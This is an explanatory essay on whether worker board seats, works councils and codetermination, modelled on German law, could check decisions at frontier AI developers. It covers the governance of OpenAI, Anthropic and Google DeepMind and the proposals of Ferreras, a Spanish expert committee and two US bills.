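# Worker Board Representation and Codetermination as a Check on AI Developers

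## Boards, worker directors and who governs AI developers now

Codetermination is the legal right of employees to take part in governing their company, through seats on its board, an elected workplace council, or both. Germany has the best-known system, and its larger companies have had worker directors (board members whom employees elect or nominate) for more than seventy years. Some scholars and campaigners now want a version of codetermination at frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. They hope that staff with a formal vote would slow down dangerous decisions, though staff might speed them up instead.

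### What a board decides and who elects it

A board of directors stands between a company's owners and its managers. According to Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the board selects and oversees the leadership, especially the chief executive, and the executives hire and manage the employees. Boards also approve large and rare decisions, such as mergers, new share issues and top executives' pay.

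Boards do not run the company from week to week, and a director who wants to stop the release of an AI model may find that the decision never reaches the board. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, an internal advisory group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive or a delegate then decides whether it is safe enough to release. The position at Anthropic is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar whom Stokel-Walker interviewed, could not recall any explicit rule in the company's share prospectus that sends this decision to the board. A director therefore influences releases mostly through the choice of chief executive and the chief executive's beliefs about what the board will tolerate.

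In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, with one vote per share, but technology founders often keep a special class of shares with extra votes. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of shares, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in Lichtenberg (2026), *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*.

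American and British companies normally have a single board, which often includes the chief executive alongside outside directors. A German stock corporation has two. The management board runs the business, while the supervisory board appoints, oversees and can dismiss the managers, and nobody may sit on both at once. In companies above a certain size, worker directors hold a third or half of the seats on the supervisory board. This difference matters for anyone who wants to copy the German practice in America, because a worker director on a single board would share responsibility for strategy with the executives being overseen.

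A worker director owes the company the same legal duties as every other director and does not take instructions from the workers who elected them. A board member who draws a salary from the company is not a worker director unless the staff elected them. For example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, sits on its board, but the staff did not elect him.

### Four kinds of staff influence

A board seat gives employees a vote on the board's decisions and access to the related papers. But on a board of seven, the other six directors can always outvote a lone worker director.

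A works council is an elected employee body inside a workplace, separate from the company's board. German employers must inform and consult it on many subjects, and they need its agreement on some, including working hours and technical systems that monitor staff. These powers over how people work are strong, but they do not extend to what the company sells, so a works council could not veto a new AI model on the ground that it endangers the public.

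A union contract is negotiated between a trade union and the employer. American law requires employers to bargain with a recognised union over pay, hours and working conditions, but mostly leaves decisions about products to management. A union could still ask for terms that affect safety, such as protection for an engineer who refuses a task, but the employer would be free to say no.

Staff can put informal pressure on a company without any legal right to do so. They write open letters, talk to journalists, refuse work or resign, and where their skills are scarce, the threat of leaving can have more influence than any vote. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, but he returned four days later after heavy pressure from investors and what Stokel-Walker calls an unprecedented employee revolt.

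### OpenAI

According to *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's statement on its October 2025 restructuring, a charity called the OpenAI Foundation controls the company's business, OpenAI Group PBC. A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a US for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' returns.

The Foundation holds 26% of the business, but its control rests on its authority, under a memorandum with California's attorney general, to appoint and remove every director of the business. Not For Private Gain, a campaign that followed the restructuring, describes this power a little more narrowly, saying that only the Foundation may hire the directors but that its right to fire them is not exclusive. Employees own a large block of OpenAI's shares, but this gives them no vote on the directors. They have no vote on the Foundation's board either, because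 the Foundation is a charity with no shareholders and its board fills its own vacancies.

OpenAI's two boards only slightly resemble the German arrangement, because largely the same people sit on both. The two new directors announced by the OpenAI Foundation, David Vélez of the digital bank Nubank and Robin Vince of the American bank BNY, joined both boards. A critic whom Fortune (2026) interviewed argued that the directors are no more constrained now than their predecessors were in 2023. He did not expect them to do anything wild in the near term, but he said a governance arrangement has to work for decades, under successors who may be less congenial. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that she thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the charity with little control over the business. But she also thought people who sit on both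 boards would find it hard not to be dazzled by the potential profits.

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has the most direct power over releases. It can require changes to safety procedures and halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI has kept some distance between this committee and the business. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. So does Paul Christiano, whose appointment the Foundation announced in September 2026, although he also attends the company's board as a non-voting observer.

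### Anthropic

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, is also a public benefit corporation. Its shares began trading publicly on 19 November 2026. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the preliminary prospectus it filed that October, sets out five classes of shares, and Lichtenberg adds some detail on who holds them.

| Class | Holder | Votes | Claim on profits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
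| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share on general matters, never more than 49.9% of the total | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the total on general matters | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Election and removal of most directors | No |
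| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

The board has seven seats. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of five trustees with no financial interest in the company, appoints and removes four of the directors. The founders choose the other three through their single Class F share. Outside investors used to elect one of those three, and they chose Yasmin Razavi of the venture capital firm Spark Capital.

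The trust gained this power in stages. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an original design in which the trust chose one of five directors, with a second and a third to follow as time passed or the company raised more money. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that the trust's appointees had become a majority of the board. In an online discussion of whether the trust really elects a majority, the business ethicist Kingston quoted the announcement and answered "Kinda". Six months later one of the trust's four seats was vacant, so its appointees no longer held a majority. According to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, that left three directors from the trust and three from elsewhere, and the company's charter at the time allowed the chief executive to break a tie.

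The trustees choose their own successors. In October 2026 they were Neil Shah, the trust's chair and head of the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist. One seat was vacant. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought might help preserve the company's mission or might raise doubts about the trustees' independence. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the trust has no authority over daily management or strategy. Its influence therefore depends on the directors it picks and the advice it gives. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged that the trust looks like a good governance body but not like an AI safety body.

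If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, its votes follow the split among Class A holders. The share disappears once the founders' joint company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days. The trust may well outlast the founders' control. Ending it takes either a vote of 85% of the ordinary shareholders or the trust's own decision to withdraw with the board's approval, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by the technology site TechCrunch.

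None of Anthropic's directors was chosen by its staff, but employees can get a vote on one seat. According to 凤凰网, one of the trust's four directors is a "designated" director. When the trust nominates this director, or removes the director without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can withhold its approval and put the decision to an employee vote.

On this description, the staff settle a dispute between the board and the trust only when the board's committee sends it to them. They do not start the vote or propose a candidate. The seat could still matter a great deal, because the three directors whom the founders elect and the designated director together make four out of seven. Mowshowitz probably had this in mind when he concluded that the founders can overrule the trust with the employees' help. If so, his conclusion needs a qualification. The employees could keep a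 sitting director whom the trust wanted to remove, or reject a new one, but they could not install a person of the founders' choosing. The founders would gain a majority only if the designated director happened to side with them.

### Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind has no comparable structure because it is a unit of Alphabet, Google's parent company, rather than a separate company with outside shareholders. Its leaders answer to Alphabet's management. Google bought DeepMind, then a London start-up, in 2014. DeepMind's leaders negotiated for years for a more independent legal form, but Google ended the talks in 2021. In 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory.

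Alphabet is an ordinary American corporation, with no trust or foundation above it and no public benefit purpose in its charter. Its shareholders elect the whole board every year. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, have long held a majority of the votes between them through shares that carry ten votes each, so in practice nobody becomes or remains a director if both of them object. No seats are reserved for employees. If employees did elect a director, most of the voters would be people who work on search, advertising, cloud computing and other products, because Alphabet employs well over 100,000 people and only a few thousand of them work at its AI laboratory.

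### Which way staff might push

The first argument for giving staff more than this is that the people who train and test a model see its failures before any director does. Directors may never hear of a failure that management would prefer to play down. A worker director could report an alarming test result directly to the board, which can replace the executives. Staff may also care about the danger for its own sake and be willing to give up a product launch because of it.

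One argument against giving employees board votes is that many of them own shares or options in the company, which can become more valuable if it releases a product before a rival does. These employees might press a hesitant board to move faster, and a vote would add legal force to the pressure they can already exert by threatening to leave.

Anthropic's staff vote could protect either a reckless director or a cautious one. If the trustees wanted to remove the designated director for waving through a reckless release, and the board's committee objected, employees could vote to keep that director, and their shares might gain value as a result. If the trustees had instead grown careless and wanted to remove the most cautious person on the board, employees could keep that person in place under the same rules.

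## How German codetermination distributes seats, votes and information

Anthropic's employees vote only when a board committee refers a dispute to them. In Germany, employees have a right to elect directors in most companies above a certain size. The strongest version of that right began as an attempt to restrain a dangerous industry.

### Origins in coal and steel

German labour movements had demanded a share in governing companies since the revolutions of 1848 and 1849, according to *Codetermination and power in the workplace*, a review of history and evidence by the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank. They made progress only when employers were weak. In November 1918, after military defeat and under threat of revolution, employers' associations recognised the unions and accepted works councils in firms with 50 or more employees. A 1920 law required worker representation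 in every workplace of firms with 20 or more employees. The Nazis later banned labour groups and imprisoned or murdered union leaders.

Employers were weak again after 1945. Leaders of heavy industry had helped to finance the Nazis, and their firms had supplied the machinery of both world wars. To prevent a repetition, the Allies passed a statute in 1948 that imposed parity representation, in which worker directors hold half the board's seats, on large iron, coal and steel firms. The statute is a precedent for using worker directors to protect people outside the company, but poor evidence that this works, because the occupation and then a democratic constitution also kept the steelworks out of a dictator's hands.

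The unions liked parity so much that they dropped their demand for nationalisation and campaigned to extend it to the whole economy. The West German parliament preserved parity for coal, iron and steel in the *Act on the Co-determination of Employees in the Supervisory and Management Boards* (1951). By 1952, employers had recovered enough to keep parity out of other industries, where a new law gave workers only a third of the seats. The unions saw this as a defeat. The *Act on One-Third Participation of Employees in the Supervisory Board* (2004) has since replaced those rules but left the workers' share at one third.

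In 1976 a government led by the Social Democrats raised the workers' share of board seats to half in companies with more than 2,000 employees. In return, its coalition partner, the business-friendly Free Democrats, obtained a tie-breaking vote for the owners. Nine companies and 29 employers' associations challenged the new *Act on the Co-determination of Employees* (1976) as a violation of shareholders' property rights. *Worker Directors* (Addison and Schnabel, 2009) reports that the Federal Constitutional Court upheld the Act in 1979, arguing that the tie-breaking vote still protected shareholders. The Act covered 721 companies in 2006.

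### Who fills the workers' seats

Three sets of rules are now in force, and a company's size and industry decide which one applies.

| | Coal, iron and steel | Medium-sized companies | Large companies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Law in force | 1951 | 2004 (successor to 1952) | 1976 |
| Employees | More than 1,000 | More than 500 | More than 2,000 |
| Supervisory board | 11, 15 or 21 members | A multiple of three | 12, 16 or 20 members |
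| Workers' side | Half, leaving aside one neutral member | One third | Half |
| If the two sides disagree | The neutral member decides | The owners' side has the majority | The chair has a casting vote |

If an AI developer with 5,000 employees fell under the 1976 Act, six of its 12 supervisory directors would represent the workers. Two of the six would be union nominees, who need not work for the company, although their union must have members there or elsewhere in the corporate group. One of the other four would have to be a senior manager from below the management board, which would leave three seats for ordinary employees. Senior managers choose the candidates for the senior manager's seat in their own ballot, and the whole workforce then votes on them.

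In companies with up to 8,000 employees, staff normally elect their directors directly. In larger ones they elect delegates, roughly one for every 90 voters, and the delegates choose the directors. Employee candidates need a year's service. Staff can recall one of their directors, but only with three quarters of the votes cast. Employees of subsidiaries count as employees of the parent company and vote for its board. If Alphabet were a German company, other staff would therefore heavily outnumber those of its AI laboratory in these elections.

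Under the 1951 Act, unions have more influence over board seats in coal and steel. On an 11-member board, the workers' side has five members: two employees and three people whom the union federations propose, one of whom must be an outsider. The outsider may not work for the company, a union or an employers' association, or have a significant economic interest in the company. The works councils vote on all five, and the shareholders' meeting must accept the result. A union federation can object to an employee candidate whom it does not trust to act responsibly towards both the company and the wider economy. If the works councils reject the objection, either side can take it to the labour ministry for a final decision.

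On boards where workers hold one-third of the seats, most of the workers' directors are employees. If there are only one or two, they must be employees.

Both the 1976 Act and the 2004 Act exempt companies that directly and mainly pursue charitable, scientific, educational or political aims, as well as those that report news or publish opinion. An AI developer might claim the scientific exemption, but one that earns billions from subscriptions would probably struggle to show that science is its main aim.

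### How the boards break a tie

Control of a board under the 1976 Act depends largely on who chairs it. A candidate for chair or vice-chair needs two thirds of all the seats. If the board cannot reach that figure, the owners' side elects the chair and the workers' side elects the vice-chair, so the owners can always secure the chair. If a vote is tied, the board votes again on the same question. If the second vote is also tied, the chair, but never the vice-chair, gets an extra vote, called a casting vote, to break the tie.

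On a board of 20, ten owners' directors who vote together win by 11 votes to ten, because the chair's second vote breaks the tie. They may not need that vote, since the senior manager on the workers' side might vote with them. The workers' side can decide a question only when the owners' directors are divided. If one owners' director joins a united workers' side, it wins by 11 to nine, and there is no tie for the chair to break.

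Appointing an executive can take up to three rounds of voting. In the first, a candidate needs two thirds of the members' votes. On a board of 20 that means 14, so the owners need the votes of at least four worker directors. If the vote fails, a committee with two members from each side has a month to propose a name, and a simple majority of the members is then enough. If that also fails, the board votes again and the chair can use the casting vote. Dismissals follow the same steps. A united workers' side can therefore delay the choice of a chief executive and force a negotiation, but it cannot prevent the appointment.

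Coal and steel companies have no casting vote of this kind. Their boards have an odd number of members, including a neutral one who belongs to neither side. On a board of eleven, the other ten propose this person by a majority that must include at least three of the owners' directors and three of the workers'. Like the outsiders on each side, the neutral member cannot work for the company or have a significant financial interest in it. When the two sides are split, each has to persuade the neutral member to win the vote.

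Even here the owners have an advantage if the ten cannot agree on a neutral member. Two people from each side then form a conciliation committee, which proposes three candidates to the shareholders' meeting. The shareholders can reject all three for serious reasons, and a court then reviews the rejection. If the court upholds it, the committee proposes three more. If the court also upholds a second rejection, or the committee proposes no one, the shareholders choose the neutral member themselves.

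Worker directors in coal and steel have one outright veto, over the appointment and dismissal of the labour director, the management board member responsible for personnel matters. The supervisory board cannot make either decision if most of the worker directors vote against it. Companies under the 1976 Act must also have a labour director, but their worker directors have no such veto.

### What the supervisory board controls

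The supervisory board appoints the members of the management board for up to five years at a time and sets their pay. It can dismiss them early only for a serious reason, such as a gross breach of duty, inability to manage the company or a vote of no confidence by the shareholders.

The supervisory board must also consent to certain types of transaction, which either the company's articles or the board itself must list. Acquisitions and large investments are typical entries. An AI developer could presumably add the release of any model above a certain level of capability, so that its supervisory board would vote on a decision that may never reach the boards of American developers. However, adding an item takes a majority, so the owners' side could block it. If the board refused its consent to a release, the managers could ask the shareholders' meeting to overrule it, which takes three quarters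 of the votes cast.

The rules on information give a minority more power. Managers must report to the board on their plans at least once a year, on the state of the business every quarter and, if possible in advance, on transactions that could seriously affect profits or liquidity. Any single member can demand a further report to the whole board on the company's affairs. A member can also demand a meeting, which the chair must hold within two weeks. If the chair refuses, the member can call the meeting. One worker director at an AI developer could therefore bring a failed safety test before the whole board without winning a vote, but hiring an outside expert to examine the test would take a majority.

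The managers run the business on their own responsibility, and the supervisory board cannot take over their work, even unanimously. Shareholders decide on dividends, new share issues and the dissolution of the company. Sadowski (2021), in *Board-Level Codetermination in Germany*, adds that the board usually meets only four times a year, the legal minimum. That is infrequent for a company that releases a new model every couple of months.

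Parent companies also have an exemption. When a company covered by the 1976 Act owns at least a quarter of another covered company, its supervisory board decides how to use that stake in choosing the other company's directors or breaking it up, but only the votes of the owners' representatives count.

### Loyalty and secrecy

Members of the supervisory board must put the company's interest ahead of the interests of the group they come from. Sadowski describes the company's interest as its long-term earning power and competitiveness. Members have wide discretion in judging this interest, and they exceed that discretion only if they are grossly careless or take irresponsible risks.

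A worker director who wants to stop a dangerous product can easily meet this duty if the danger would bring the company lawsuits, lost customers or tighter regulation. The duty is harder to meet when other people would bear the damage and the company would keep the profit. Sadowski notes that German company law also treats the public interest and the interests of employees as worth protecting. The director could appeal to those interests, but the rest of the board would not have to agree.

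Worker directors often face conflicts of loyalty, especially if they are union officials. In Germany, it is an open question whether union officials on the board should vote on the company's response to a strike their union has called. Swedish law excludes worker directors from decisions about collective bargaining and industrial action.

Supervisory directors must also keep the board's deliberations and confidential reports secret, and they may have to pay damages if their breach of duty harms the company. The secrecy is meant to help the two sides compromise, since members who argue in public find it harder to make concessions. Under this rule, a worker director who learns of an alarming test result can raise it with the board but cannot warn colleagues or tell a journalist. The law forbids the company to punish worker directors or hold back their careers because of their board work, but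 they are still bound by secrecy.

Staff who accept a seat on these terms could lose some of their influence, because open letters and resignations put pressure on a company only if people hear the reasons for them. In 1919, a committee of Norway's Labour Party and trade unions raised a related concern, warning that a worker on the board would become morally responsible for the company's management without a matching chance to influence it. *What Does Codetermination Do?* (Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, 2021) quotes this warning from a later history. Sadowski cites a similar verdict on modern Germany from the sociologist Jansen, who thought that worker directors have to cooperate with management and oppose it at the same time, and called the result "institutionalised failure".

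### How a voice could improve information

Worker directors might still change decisions without winning votes, if their presence changes what managers and staff know about each other. The best-known version of this argument is in Freeman and Lazear's *An Economic Analysis of Works Councils* (1994), which models information moving in both directions.

Managers would like to know what staff want and what they would give up to get it. Staff have a reason to hide this, because managers could use an honest answer to drive a harder bargain. If elected representatives have some say over how managers use the answer, staff risk less by being honest and managers get more accurate information.

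Managers sometimes need staff to accept longer hours or lower pay to get the company through a bad year. Staff know that managers would like such concessions in good years too, so they have little reason to believe a claim of hardship. They may refuse even when the claim is true, and the company may then fail although both sides would have preferred a deal. Representatives who have seen the figures can tell whether the crisis is real, and their colleagues are more likely to believe them than to believe the managers.

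Owners may not set up councils voluntarily, even if councils make companies more productive. Freeman and Lazear's explanation is that giving workers power changes how the surplus is divided as well as its size. Suppose a council raises the total surplus from 100 to 110 and the workers' share from 20% to 30%, with the rest going to the owners. The workers' income rises from 20 to 33, but the owners' falls from 80 to 77, so the owners will oppose the council. The model therefore gives a reason for the law to require councils while limiting how much of the surplus they can claim.

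The argument needs some adjustment before it applies to AI companies' boards. Addison and Schnabel point out that the model describes works councils, which have firm rights over certain workplace decisions, whereas most worker directors can be outvoted on everything. The model also concerns pay and preferences rather than danger. One can extend it to safety, since an engineer may report a flaw more readily if staff representatives have a say in what happens next, and less readily if the likely result is a reprimand for delaying the launch. This extension holds only if the representatives have real influence.

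Works councils may also slow decisions down. Freeman and Lazear report that many European employers and unions believe they do. In most industries this is a disadvantage. Someone who thinks AI developers move too fast might welcome it, although a slower process would also delay safety improvements.

### What worker directors do with their seats

Jäger, Noy and Schoefer, who also wrote the EPI paper, gathered interviews, surveys and case studies of worker directors across Europe. Much of the evidence comes from Sweden and Finland, where workers have a minority of the seats, so it may understate what worker directors can do on German boards where they hold half the seats.

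Worker directors do pass information upwards. A French worker director said that the owners' representatives "live in their bubble" and are often surprised by things that workers find basic. A Finnish worker director reported being consulted by managers, and thought this was because they felt cut off from the staff. The owners' side seems to value this information. In one survey, 61% of Swedish directors thought worker directors were good for the company, and only 9% thought they did harm. EPI's paper acknowledges that the owners' side may find this advice easy to welcome because they are free to ignore it.

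The evidence on whether information flows from the board to workers is more mixed. An Austrian worker director who was also the chief union negotiator said that knowing the company's finances helped greatly in wage talks. In recessions, some German companies have agreed with worker representatives to cut pay and hours instead of jobs, the kind of concession Freeman and Lazear's model predicts. But many of the worker directors interviewed had little or no contact with union or workplace representatives, and a Norwegian one said that all the financial information useful in bargaining was public anyway.

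Worker directors' influence depends heavily on the subject of the decision. In Sweden, 96% of managing directors said worker directors had a large or very large influence on working conditions. Among Finnish worker representatives, 30% thought they could improve working conditions, 15% that they could affect wages, and fewer than 5% that they could affect strategy. Jäger and colleagues conclude that worker directors have practically no influence on strategy. Deciding when to release a new AI model is much closer to strategy than to working conditions.

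Worker directors have limited influence partly because they are outnumbered. One in France had not managed to overturn a single vote since taking office in 1999. Managers also often settle matters before the board meets, leaving worker directors to negotiate details at most. But some worker directors hold back by choice. One in Austria said that running the company was management's task and that he or she did not interfere. Others defer to the owners' representatives because they think staff benefit when the company does well. At an AI developer, the same belief could lead worker directors to support a profitable but risky launch.

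The German interviews show much the same preference for agreement, even though the two sides have equal numbers. Sadowski draws on 89 anonymous interviews that Raabe conducted in 2005 and 2006 with supervisory board members of Germany's largest listed companies. The owners' and workers' sides usually met separately before board meetings, and each settled on a common position. The chair was often the only owners' representative in direct contact with the workers' side, and the vice-chair might be the only worker director to speak at the board meeting. Nearly all worker directors no longer saw themselves as a counterweight to management. Chairs used the casting vote mainly during major restructurings, when jobs were at stake.

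Sadowski cites research finding that shareholder and worker representatives on German boards shared an interest in keeping the company competitive and tended to shift the burden of their compromises onto less secure or foreign workers. Many worker directors also lead works councils, so they come to the board with the core workforce's jobs and conditions in mind.

Counting votes probably understates worker directors' influence. Managers may drop a plan because they expect resistance, and the worker directors may never hear of it. In the clearest German example, the workers' side rarely opposed a candidate for the management board, but when it did, the owners usually withdrew the candidate, even though the chair's casting vote would have let them push the appointment through.

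## Proposals to give staff of AI developers seats or votes

The most far-reaching proposal for AI developers would deny the owners' side a tie-breaking vote and let staff veto major decisions. Other proposals would reserve a third, 40% or half of board seats for staff, or let each company choose its own arrangement.

### Ferreras's case for a staff veto

Isabelle Ferreras, a sociologist at the University of Louvain and a fellow of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, argues for a veto in *Ethical and Safe AI Development* (2025). She starts with the difficulty of regulating AI from outside. The technology keeps changing, and the people who build it learn what it can do long before officials do. Officials who act early, on poor information, may forbid useful work. If they wait, the companies may become powerful enough to accept only the rules that suit them. Even good rules arrive late because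 officials must first understand a system, choose a remedy and put it into force, and companies have great freedom in the meantime.

Better protection for whistleblowers would lead staff to disclose some of what they know. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI director, recommended it to a US Senate subcommittee in September 2024, along with government regulation and industry standards. Ferreras considers whistleblower protection too weak, because companies can offer departing employees generous packages in return for their silence.

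Ferreras then argues that AI differs from products such as cars. A regulator can require seat belts because a car has a known use and a short list of possible safety features. AI developers keep changing what a system is for and how it works while they build it, so someone who cares about the consequences has to be present when they decide. Staff are already there, and she calls them the real experts. But investors can ignore their advice, so she concludes that staff need a power investors cannot override.

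Her design is a dual-majority board, on which a major decision needs a majority of the investors' representatives and a majority of the workers' representatives. The two groups would sit as separate chambers and choose the top management together. Because the chambers vote separately, each could veto the main strategic decisions regardless of how many seats it had. The workers' chamber would represent all the company's workers, whom she calls "labour investors" because they invest their work in it. She compares a company run by shareholders alone to Britain governed by the House of Lords without the House of Commons. Worker cooperatives would go further, but she thinks existing corporations could adopt a dual majority now.

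The argument about delay counts partly against her own proposal, because legislators would need time to give the workers' chamber the legal force she wants. Once in place, though, a law about who makes decisions would not have to name the next danger, so unlike ordinary regulation, it would not go out of date with each new model.

The scope of the veto would depend on what counts as a main strategic decision. Ferreras wants staff to contribute their critical judgement whenever a company makes a choice about AI, but a chamber that met as rarely as a German supervisory board could review only a few of these choices. If the law listed mergers and budgets but left out model releases, the chief executive could go on approving releases alone. Ferreras also leaves open what would happen if the chambers could not agree on a chief executive. German law settles such disputes with a casting vote, which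 a dual-majority board lacks.

### Spain's expert committee and the Westminster conference

In February 2025 Spain's labour minister, Yolanda Díaz, set up the International High-Level Expert Committee on Democracy at Work, chaired by Ferreras. Its task was to work out how to apply an article of the Spanish constitution that promises workers a voice in their companies and access to ownership. The committee published its answer a year later in *Two Promises to Those Who Work* (2026), and adapted parts of it to AI in the June 2026 booklet *Towards a Right to Shape AI*.

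The committee would require companies in every industry to give worker directors a third of the board's seats if they have 50 to 1,000 employees, and half if they have more. The whole workforce would elect these directors, who would have the same rights and duties as other directors, including access to strategic information and seats on board committees. The committee modelled its rule for larger companies on the full parity of German coal and steel, where the owners' chair has no casting vote. A company could instead agree with its staff to give the works council as much voting weight as the board, which comes close to Ferreras's two chambers.

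One of the committee's arguments is democratic: a company's decisions govern its workers' lives, so it should have their consent. That supports giving staff a say over working conditions, but it is a weaker argument for giving them power over products that may harm other people. If an AI model endangers the public, the same principle would seem to give the public a vote too. The committee's other arguments fit this case better. It says that workers know the business best, that their ethical intuitions should guide what the company makes, and that they are more likely than shareholders to put the environment and local communities ahead of quick gains.

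Spanish company law would have little direct effect on the leading developers. At most, it would give employees seats on the board of an American developer's Spanish subsidiary, which does not decide when to release a model.

The booklet also contains a proposal for a staff veto over AI at work. An employer would need majority votes from both the board and the European Works Council to introduce an AI system that shapes people's jobs, for example in recruitment, monitoring or production. The council is an elected body for staff of multinational companies and currently has rights only to information and consultation. The company would have to pay for an AI expert to advise the council.

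This veto applies to employers that use AI and does not cover selling AI to the public. But AI developers' own staff use new models for programming and research, sometimes before the public can, and a works council could argue that this use shapes the content of their work. If that argument succeeded, the council could block a model's use inside the company, though it would have no say over the model's release. European Works Councils exist only in companies with at least 1,000 employees, including at least 150 in each of two EU countries. Alphabet easily meets that test, but smaller developers may not.

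The campaign reached the British parliament on 20 November 2026, when Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, hosted an invitation-only conference at the Palace of Westminster on worker voice inside frontier AI developers. The programme, Democratic Intelligence's *AI: Worker Voice as Critical Internal Condition* (2026), lists Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI and a labour centre at Harvard Law School as conveners, with 100 places for policymakers, developers' staff, trade unionists and scholars. The organisers planned to end the day with a public pledge, at a session where Díaz would speak and Kidron and Ferreras would chair. A pledge does not legally bind a company that declines to sign it, so its value would depend on whether any developer signed.

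The essay, the Spanish report and the conference are not independent endorsements, because Ferreras wrote the essay, chaired the committee and co-founded Democratic Intelligence, the organisation that coordinated the conference. Jeremias Adams-Prassl, an Oxford law professor on the committee, was due to chair a session at the conference.

### Two bills in the US Congress

Two American bills, neither written with AI in mind, would give workers fewer seats than the Spanish committee proposes but would apply to the companies that build the leading models. They are Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Accountable Capitalism Act* (2024) and Representative Jesús "Chuy" García's *Reward Work Act* (2023).

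| | Accountable Capitalism Act | Reward Work Act |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Workers' share of seats | At least 40% | At least one third |
| Who votes | Employees, contractors and interns, but not managers who shape policy | Employees as labour law defines them, with one vote each |
| Companies covered | US companies with more than $1 billion in yearly receipts | Companies listed on a US stock exchange |
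| OpenAI | Covered | Not covered unless it lists its shares |
| Anthropic | Covered | Covered since its listing in November 2026 |
| Google DeepMind | Only through Alphabet's board | Only through Alphabet's board |
| Status in December 2026 | Lapsed in January 2025 | With a House committee |

Neither bill is close to becoming law. Warren first introduced hers in August 2018 and again on 11 December 2024, weeks before that Congress ended and the bill lapsed. She does not appear to have reintroduced it since. García reintroduced the *Reward Work Act* (2026) on 30 April, and the House sent it to the Financial Services Committee. PRIA's bill-tracking summary lists eight co-sponsors and no recorded votes. The 2023 version had 29 co-sponsors on its first day. The current bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

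Warren's stated reason for her proposal is that a company that serves only its shareholders makes the rich richer and leaves workers behind, because the richest tenth of American households own about 93% of the shares that Americans hold (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, *Warren Renews Fight for Economic Growth That Benefits Workers*, 2024). This reasoning treats workers and shareholders as different people. At AI developers, many workers are also shareholders, so a board seat for staff would do less to balance the shareholders' interests.

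Her bill would also require every company it covers to obtain a federal charter, and the company's directors to weigh shareholders' financial interests against those of everyone the company materially affects, including local communities. A worker director who opposed a dangerous release could appeal to that duty even if the release would be profitable. OpenAI and Anthropic already have a similar duty as public benefit corporations, but Alphabet does not. The duty would be hard to enforce, however, because only the company itself or shareholders with at least 2% of a class of its shares could sue over it, which excludes staff and injured outsiders.

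A company that went 180 days without enough worker directors would face a fine of $50,000 to $100,000 a day. That is at most $36.5 million a year, which a leading AI developer could easily afford. A much more serious threat is that the government could also revoke the company's charter.

Warren's bill would give worker directors an effective veto over a company's political spending, which would need the approval of 75% of its directors as well as 75% of its shareholders. On a board of 20, 15 directors would have to approve. If eight worker directors voted against a donation to defeat candidates who favour AI regulation, the other 12 could not approve it.

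The Reward Work Act, a simpler bill, would bar a company from listing its shares on a national exchange unless its employees chose a third of the board. It would also stop listed companies from buying back shares on the open market. Listed companies would have two years to comply. A developer could avoid the board rule by staying private, but that would not exempt it from Warren's bill.

On Anthropic's board of seven, a third of the seats is 2.3 and 40% is 2.8, so both bills would give staff three seats. The bills do not specify which current directors the staff representatives would replace. If they replaced the founders' directors, they would share the board with the Long-Term Benefit Trust's four appointees, but if they replaced three of those appointees, the trust would have only one left. At OpenAI, Warren's bill would end the Foundation's power to appoint every director. Anyone who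 trusts these bodies to put safety first would have to count their lost seats as a drawback.

A newer bill from Representative Pramila Jayapal, who co-sponsored the 2023 Reward Work Act, applies Warren's charter idea to AI. It would require every AI company to hold a public charter to operate in the United States, according to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter* (2026).

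### What a developer could adopt without a new law

Companies could also give staff more power voluntarily. Google employees called for an employee representative in 2018, among other demands about sexual harassment at work (Palladino 2019, *21st Century Corporate Governance*). In the Collective Intelligence Project's *Shared Code*, Nathan Schneider, Divya Siddarth and Joal Stein collect options for frontier AI developers and call for the broadest possible electorate, from elite engineers to support staff.

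Their mildest option is a committee of workers with a say in decisions that managers usually make alone. Another is to place the company under a trust with a fixed purpose and reserve some seats for employees. Anthropic already has a trust that elects directors, so it could perhaps adopt a version of this without completely restructuring.

A company could also give staff shares with extra votes. The biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks did this when it went public in 2021, giving each employee share ten votes. Under that rule, employees with a tenth of all the shares would cast just over half the votes (100 votes against 90 in a company with 100 shares). Schneider and his co-authors expect employees to gain control of Ginkgo's board over time. But votes that come with shares favour founders and early employees, who own the most shares and would gain most from a profitable launch. The Reward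 Work Act would instead give each employee one vote, however many shares they own.

The paper's reasons include the wider range of views that staff would bring and the example of Germany, where it says codetermination has encouraged investment in capital assets instead of payments to shareholders. The German example does not support the hope that staff would slow AI down, because much of an AI developer's capital investment goes into computing power, and more computing power would normally mean stronger models sooner.

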